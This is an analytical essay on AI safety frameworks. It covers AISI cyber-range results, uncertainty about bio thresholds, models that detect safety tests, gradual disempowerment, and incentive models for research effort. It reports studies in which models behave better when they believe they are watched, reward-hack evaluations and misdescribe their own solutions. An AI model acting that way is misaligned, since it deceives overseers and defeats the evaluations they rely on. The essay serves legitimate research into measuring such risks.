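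Cyber capability is easier to measure than biological capability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has to do much of what it would do in a real one, and nobody needs eight weeks of laboratory training for the test. Testers can also run the same attack ten times and repeat the test on each new model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, first assessed their cyber abilities in chat, then used capture-the-flag exercises. In these, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end.

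"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

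A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. (An earlier account, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, put it at 2 of 10.)

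The small number of attempts is a problem here too, though a milder one. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement was real, a developer can't assume that test results for one version of a model apply to the next, even when both have the same name.

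AISI has had more trouble with tests becoming too easy. It also keeps a set of shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task a model can complete reliably. To keep results comparable over time, it limits models on these tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the limit. If AISI removes the limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate the estimate. So AISI has to restrict models to get an estimate, while a developer checking a threshold needs to know the most a model can do.

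The Last Ones also leaves out most of what makes real networks hard to attack. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI needs to know this to apply its Critical threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, a model is Critical if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

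AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, in which it planted no route for an attacker to find. It published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The models also carried out experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

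Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The institute had spent five months building it, and models solved it the first time it was used. The test can still show that Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how much more, because Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded.

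AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports. More computing time, better tools or a human partner might well improve the results. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several problems that could make the models look more capable than they are. A misconfigured router let the model pass off its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range had defensive software this time, but no human or AI security team responded to the attack. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which is right for measuring what the models can do but overstates what the public could do with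 them.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. This seems reasonable, since the network was hardened and the models needed no human help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious about real networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

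Testing for cyber ability is therefore much better than testing for biological ability, but it is slow. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the best models. AISI spent about that long building Zero Energy.

### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Easy tests are most useful while models fail them. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. Failing is therefore good evidence that the risk is low, but passing is much weaker evidence that the risk is high, as the novice trial showed.

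Anthropic (2026) calls the resulting position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The trial by Hong and colleagues had this problem even before it ended. Participants got access to two new models in the last weeks, one only four days before the end.

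When tests don't clearly show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer's response depends on where it puts the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards only once tests show that the model has crossed the threshold will add no new ones, while a developer that adds them unless tests show that the model is below the threshold must add them.

In May 2025, Anthropic took the second approach. It turned on its level 3 safeguards though it had not established that any model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and Anthropic says it developed better ones because its policy required them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with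 extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI did the same for cyber in August 2026, when Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and increased protection against theft of the model. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. By the time AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had been treating Astra as Critical for three months, so waiting for the better test would have delayed the precautions. In biology, by contrast, the novice trial came out nine months after Anthropic had acted, and its results still left it unclear whether the precautions had been necessary.

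At least for these two risks, companies treated uncertainty about the result as a reason to act, so a threshold can prompt work even when measurement fails. This is a problem for any version of the streetlight critique in which companies act only on what they can measure well.

This reply has limits, though. Anthropic could be cautious because it could add the level 3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. It doubts this will remain true at higher levels, where its old policy might have required security that no company can achieve without help from governments. When precautions are that demanding, a company could just as easily treat an unclear result as a reason to delay them. Unclear results also make it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened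 its case, which was one of its reasons for replacing the policy.

Critics can also point out that "cannot rule out" is a strange standard to apply only to biology and cyber, since nobody can rule out that a capable model has misaligned goals either. Companies acted on biology and cyber because models had begun to pass tests that earlier models failed, so they could no longer cite those failures as evidence of safety. A company with no such test for a risk may never be prompted to act, however large the risk becomes.

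The streetlight critique needs rewording to fit this evidence, which shows at most that safety effort follows what people can test, whether or not the tests are conclusive. That is still a bias against risks for which nobody has a good test.

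## Why misaligned goals and gradual disempowerment are hard to put behind a threshold

Misaligned goals and gradual disempowerment both lack a good test, but for different reasons. A developer can test for misaligned goals, but passing results may be weak evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. It isn't clear what a developer would test to detect gradual disempowerment, because the danger comes from how a whole society uses many models.

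### What a clean record can prove

A capability test measures what a model can do, so one success is enough to show the capability. Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which showed that it could do so despite the 7 failures. Misalignment concerns what a model will do, so although one bad run proves that a model sometimes misbehaves, a model could still misbehave after a thousand good runs.

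A weak model can't carry out dangerous tasks, but a capable model with misaligned goals could behave well as easily as one with good goals.

Testers can still set an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any p that makes that chance less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the upper bound is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million comparable runs.

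The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero. But if a model handles 100 million conversations a day, a rate at the 0.03% bound would mean 30,000 bad ones. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean runs.

Now suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of the 10,000 clean runs, 9,000 would have been clean whatever the model's aims were. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound rises to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million.

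Even these figures optimistically assume that the runs are independent, that the tests resemble real use, and that someone notices every failure. Testers often write one scenario and then vary the details, so the runs may not be independent. If 10,000 runs come from 50 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the testers have only 50 independent results and a bound of about 6%. A monitor that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound.

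The higher bound of 0.3% also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test, and that the tests it fails to recognise are typical of the rest. The second assumption may well be wrong. A scenario in which a model could do serious harm probably looks more contrived than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so the tests it fails to recognise, which are the informative ones, may mostly involve mundane tasks.

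### How often models recognise tests

The 90% figure is invented, and the real one is hard to find out. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The most obvious sign is that the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden aims) in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic later reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

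*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both of these results but measures the ability differently. It asks 12 models to tell which of 746 records of AI use came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

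A score of 0.89 doesn't mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, to measure the most they could notice. A model might not consider this unprompted, or might not answer honestly. Models also raise many false alarms. Six of them labelled about half of the real coding sessions they saw as tests. That could be good news, because a model that always suspects a test has a reason to behave well, but the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

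Counting how often models remark that they are being tested isn't a reliable alternative. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did. A developer that excludes only the tests its model remarks on could keep many that the model recognised without saying so.

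The problem affects many developers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

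### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves, which it seems to do in at least some models. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by between 5 and 50 percentage points depending on the model. Because the effect varies so much between models, a tester can't measure it in one and use it to correct the results of another.

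Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, appears to cheat less when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It took only a couple of days, and the figures come from a single environment. If the finding holds up, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests could underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

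Anthropic has its own figures for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. An investigator examines each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits using tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scores how much awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high enough to connect awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

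If all those transcripts were useless as evidence, 10,000 clean tests would still leave 5,700 that count, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to only about 0.05%, which is much less alarming than the 90% example. But this correction is unreliable because, as cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure is also correct only if the tools detect awareness whenever it is present.

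### A limit on lying

xAI's numerical limit on lying, in its framework of August 2025, required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark designed to separate dishonesty from error. MASK establishes how a model answers a question when asked neutrally, then puts it under pressure to say something else. If the model contradicts its own answer, it has lied. If it was wrong all along, it has only made a mistake.

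This threshold has two advantages that most thresholds for loss of control lack. MASK is public, so outsiders can run it themselves and check the company's figure. It also measures what the model does, not just what it could do.

The limit would miss misaligned models that happen to be honest, and it could flag models that aren't misaligned. A model that lies because its operator told it to may have exactly the goals its operator wants. The limit is also lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. And models may well recognise the test, because Heidari and colleagues' method could tell test prompts taken from MASK apart from ordinary chats.

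xAI also didn't tie the number to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of frameworks. A reader couldn't tell from xAI's framework what would go wrong if a model lied 60% of the time, or which safeguards xAI would then add. The company said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It published another framework in December 2025, so the August limit may no longer be its policy.

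### How much of misalignment can be measured

Defenders of thresholds can fairly say that measurement of misalignment has improved. The startup Gray Swan now publishes figures on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. Its results range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays them from TechCrunch. With differences that large, the test is clearly detecting something, and a developer whose model cheats in most scenarios has a problem whether or not the model recognised the test.

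Low rates are harder to interpret. On peralice's own benchmark, which sets traps for models, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice suspected a fault in the grading software. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use numbers that differed from the ones in its code. It had also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied and took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and the improvement was mostly in avoiding recognisable traps.

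One way to make a test harder for a model to recognize is to take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025. But few ordinary conversations give a model a chance to do something catastrophic, so the method is best suited to finding common faults.

Another way is to alter the model's internal activity so that it no longer treats a situation as a test, and then see whether it behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including some by Anthropic, in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. This comes close to measuring how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, which is what matters. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers don't have for most frontier models. Strong interventions can also break a model. When Heidari and colleagues made one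 of their interventions too strong, the model returned empty answers.

Developers can also test whether a model could evade monitoring, rather than try to determine its goals. If it can't, its goals matter less. Google DeepMind's exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning" follow this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first level calls for automated monitoring, but as of September 2025 Google DeepMind was still working out what to do at the second. The argument is strongest for weak models. As models improve, it becomes harder to show that monitoring would catch them, and a model might also hide the ability that testers are looking for.

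Anthropic combines several of these approaches in its risk reports, which argue from many pieces of evidence that the danger is low. That is probably better than relying on one score, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. He nonetheless describes the company's method for this and other risks as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. His main objection is to the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps up to 3. (The estimate was for a newer internal model, which he considers fairly close in ability.)

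So misaligned behaviour can be measured, and critics who call it unmeasurable overstate their case. But nobody can yet establish that a capable model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. A threshold could therefore work in one direction only. If a model often misbehaved in tests, its developer would have to add precautions, but a clean record wouldn't entitle the developer to drop existing ones. This would at least avoid rewarding developers for models that are good at spotting tests.

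### How people could lose influence gradually

The best-known argument for gradual disempowerment is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most firms depend on people both as workers and as customers.
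3. If AI systems replace human work, both kinds of influence weaken. People without wages have less to spend, for example. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to others. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for weaker rules and pay for favourable publicity, which makes it richer still.
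6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the worst case, they couldn't secure food and shelter.

People might not notice gradual disempowerment at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while human decisions matter less and less. Parliament still passes laws, for example, but AI systems draft them and advise politicians on how to vote.

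Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, they would solve one problem by making another worse. People would depend on the state for their income, while the state would depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

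Much of the argument for gradual disempowerment is about incentives, and it is more convincing about their direction than their strength. Competition pushes companies to automate, and a company that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't. It is much less clear that every societal system would drift so far, and for so long, that nobody could reverse it.

### Why no single model marks the danger

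A capability threshold applies to one model, usually before release. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any model that would be alarming on its own. Kulveit and colleagues think many small changes could produce it, with no single leap in ability and no AI system deliberately seeking power.

If 20 companies each sold a model that did 4% of a country's office work, the models would together do 80% of it, but no company would reach a framework's 10% threshold. Each company could also truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make little difference, because the other 19 would take over the work.

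Kasirzadeh's warning that risks can add up across models also applies to misuse. Someone planning an attack could use one model for one step and another for the next, even if testers had found each model safe on its own. She suggests that researchers build simulators to show how models interact, but warns against relying on simulators alone because their results may not carry over to the real world.

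How much a model contributes to disempowerment also depends on what happens after its release. The same model could assist a hospital's managers or replace them, and a test before release can't show which will happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of decisions to delegate, many of them rational. It also points out that humanity, unlike a company or an army, has no central authority and no explicit objectives. That makes it hard to say who would notice that humanity was losing control, or who would be responsible for acting.

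A developer that did detect the danger would have few ways to respond. Tighter security and filters on dangerous requests help against bioweapons, but they wouldn't stop an employer from replacing its staff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the response would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI progressively, and limiting the assets that AI systems may own. These are mostly tasks for governments, and a country that took them on alone might fall behind those that didn't.

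Critics are right that the frameworks leave this risk out, but the main obstacle to including it is that a threshold for a single model is the wrong tool. A company could admit this and still be accused of ignoring the risk.

Governments might be even more prone than AI companies to focus on visible dangers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which officials in the 2040s rush from one visible economic crisis to the next while people slowly lose their role in the economy. The scenario is not evidence, but it describes a streetlight effect that would remain even if AI companies dropped their thresholds.

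### Measuring influence

Measuring disempowerment requires a definition of power, and the formal definitions conflict. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One measures how well someone could do on average across many goals they might have. A person who receives good things whatever they do scores high on this measure, even though they control nothing. Another measures how much someone's actions affect what happens next, but not whether they can affect the things they care about, so a person with a thousand trivial choices could score well.

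Reversibility also makes it hard to set a threshold for disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a lot). But even a very low score wouldn't establish that disempowerment is permanent, because people might still have a realistic way to regain their influence. If they have permanently lost every such way, it is too late for a warning.

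Anthropic has nevertheless made a start with *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest, so that nobody had to read private chats.

They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

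- It might distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user might hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user might hand over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a message to a partner exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

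These figures measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. A smaller share of conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The true rates may be higher, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

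Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, especially from about June 2025. They don't know why. New models came out around then, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to others, which is a problem for any developer that trains its models on users' approval.

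The rates are less precise than they look. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a "moderate" from the human and a "severe" from the model count as agreement. The data also come from only one company's chatbot. The tools treated each conversation separately, so they couldn't show whether someone became more dependent over months.

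A more serious limitation is that Sharma and colleagues studied a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. They say they focused on effects in individual situations because these are tractable to study. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the earlier paper. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two kinds. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much, then important work may increasingly fail to reflect anyone's values.

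Software development shows the difference between the two kinds of disempowerment. It made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment in the study. But a programmer who gives Claude a growing share of the job, with accurate beliefs and no regrets, is taking part in the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues, and those conversations wouldn't raise the study's rate. A company could therefore reduce its rate of disempowering conversations to zero while its customers automated most of the economy.

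Measuring the larger change would require data about society. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, but most of them could also shift for harmless reasons.

| Indicator | Worrying change | How it could be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Falls | People own the capital that replaces their wages |
| Share of major corporate decisions made by AI | Rises | Managers can still reverse the decisions, and do |
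| Share of popular culture made by people | Falls | Audiences still choose what they watch and read |
| Complexity of legislation | Rises | Laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI |

Tracking several of these together would help, as would watching for links between them, such as AI systems taking over lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet know how to tell useful assistance from the displacement of human influence, or where the tipping points are. Governments could collect the data now and set thresholds later. Early data would be valuable in any case, because nobody can measure the starting point afterwards.

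### Doubts about the risk itself

Some sceptics think the theory itself is flawed, as well as lacking a test. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh treat technology as driving events and people as passive. In these accounts, he says, feedback only makes things worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to react to AI according to how they think it will affect them. They may organise against it or refuse to use it, and some countries will probably respond differently from others.

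This criticism is partly right. People have often resisted new technology, and a forecast that leaves this out probably predicts too smooth a transition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition. They argue that limiting AI would become harder as companies and states gained more from it, and that a remedy in one system can weaken another. Jedlička's view isn't reassuring either, because he thinks the worst disruption may come from social conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, before the technology itself has done much.

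Others doubt that people would lose the ordinary political means to respond to gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of legal entity for AI agents, considers the objection that such entities could accumulate wealth and come to control much of the economy. It replies that taxes could redistribute the money, particularly to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

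The disagreement is mostly about whether political rights would keep their force if governments no longer needed their citizens' work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think these rights have depended on that need more than people realise. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence, but it is mixed. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

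## How a threshold draws research effort

Even if nobody can write a good threshold for misaligned goals or gradual disempowerment, research on those risks suffers only if the thresholds for other risks change what researchers do. Economists have a standard model of how that could happen, and the employee who led the revision of Anthropic's thresholds has given a detailed account of how they affected the company's work.

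### Paying for the task that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably work harder at the basic skills in the test. But their time is limited, so they would spend less of it on things the test doesn't cover, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

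In the model, an employer sets a reward for a measured task, and the worker then divides their effort between that task and an unmeasured one. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task, so the only way to encourage it is to reward the measured task less. If the measure is accurate, the best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, B₂ is what an extra hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and s is how many hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour they add to the measured one. (If the measure is noisy, the best reward is smaller, because it makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck.)

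Suppose an hour of measured work is worth $100 and an hour of unmeasured work is worth $120. If each extra hour of measured work takes half an hour from unmeasured work, the best reward for that hour is $40. If it takes a full hour, the best reward is minus $20, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is useful. But doing one task sometimes makes the other easier. If each extra hour of measured work leads to an extra half hour of unmeasured work, the best reward is $160, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

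Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and each hour spent on finishing on time is an hour taken from careful work, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Safety researchers probably would too, since many presumably chose the job because they care about the problem.

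In a frontier safety framework, the reward is permission to release a model. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2024 that once a model reached level 3 of the company's policy, the only thing standing between Anthropic and the revenue would be whether it could deploy the model safely. That put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. He liked that the policy measured whether the company had succeeded, not how much it had spent.

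This is a strong reward for one kind of safety work. Whether it is too strong depends on s, the extent to which work on safeguards takes away from work on misaligned goals, and s can't be estimated from the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy. Employers can put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. A company with a separate alignment team has partly done this. Its alignment researchers won't spend their time on a bioweapons threshold, although the threshold may still influence which team gets the next hire or block of computing time.

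### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom m work on a risk with a threshold and the other u work on a risk without one. The value of their work is √m + √u, so the two risks are equally important, and each extra researcher on a risk adds less than the one before. The company gets the most value by assigning 50 to each.

Now suppose that releases depend on meeting the threshold, so managers count the measured work double and maximise 2√m + √u. They will move researchers to the measured risk until one more there adds as much, by their count, as one more on the unmeasured risk. This happens when 1/√m = 1/(2√u), or m = 4u, so they assign 80 researchers to the measured risk and 20 to the unmeasured one.

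The company may also hire more safety researchers because of the threshold. The table shows what happens at different team sizes if the managers keep the same priorities.

| | Measured risk | Unmeasured risk | Real value, √m + √u |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold, 100 researchers | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Threshold, 100 researchers | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Threshold, 112 researchers | 90 | 22 | 14.2 |
| Threshold, 250 researchers | 200 | 50 | 21.2 |

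The threshold pulls effort towards the measured risk in all three cases. With 100 researchers, it moves 30 people away from the unmeasured risk and makes safety worse by about 5%. The loss is small because the people who moved are doing useful work. With 112 researchers, the unmeasured risk has still lost more than half of its people, but the extra work on the measured risk makes up for the loss. With 250, the unmeasured risk has as many people as it would have had without the threshold.

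A critic could object that a company with 250 researchers should assign 125 to each risk. This is a good objection if the company would have hired all 250 anyway. If it hired 150 of them only because it needed them to meet the threshold, the even split was never an option.

The example also assumes that the two risks matter equally. If the unmeasured risk mattered twice as much, making the real value √m + 2√u, moving from 50/50 to 80/20 would reduce that value by about 16%, and the company would need about 141 researchers to make up for it. So people who agree on the facts about staffing can still disagree about whether thresholds do harm, because they disagree about how dangerous misaligned goals are.

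Finally, tools that researchers build to catch people misusing a model might also help them catch a model misbehaving on its own. If those tools made each of the 20 remaining researchers two and a half times as productive, the group would do as much research as the original 50 did, despite losing 30 people.

### An experiment with hidden gems

The multitask model assumes that somebody rewards the measured task. Even without such a reward, researchers might crowd into an area because the results already found there look good. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, by Johannes Hoelzemann and three other economists, tests this with an online game. The 180 participants, recruited mainly among students in Vienna, played in groups of five.

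Each group saw five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60% chance of being a topaz (the least valuable), 20% of being a ruby and 20% of being a diamond. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what was in all the chosen mountains, and then chose again. Each player earned the full value of both their gems, even if others chose the same mountains. The experimenters revealed one gem at the start of two-thirds of the 720 rounds and none at the start of the rest.

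In some rounds, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, so an unexplored mountain was worth 4 on average. If a ruby had been revealed, a player who took it twice would earn 12. A player who explored alone could expect 4 on the first turn and 7 on the second (11 if they had found a diamond, otherwise 6 from the ruby), or 11 in total. So each player was better off taking the ruby. But if the group explored all four hidden mountains, there was a 59% chance that someone would find a diamond, which everyone could take on the second turn, so each player could expect about 13. Everyone would rather leave the exploring to someone else, so the group does worse.

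The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Revealing a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points and their earnings by about 5%, compared with rounds in which they started with no information. When there was a diamond to find, revealing a ruby made them 56% less likely to find it. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond greatly raised earnings.

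Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid nothing after more than three players had chosen it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though players still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

The economists then looked for the same pattern in genetics. For each of several thousand diseases, they took the most promising gene that researchers had linked to it by 2000. They found that diseases with a moderately promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak leads, and that the breakthrough came 2.8 years later on average. (One of their simpler comparisons gives 11 points and 1.7 years.)

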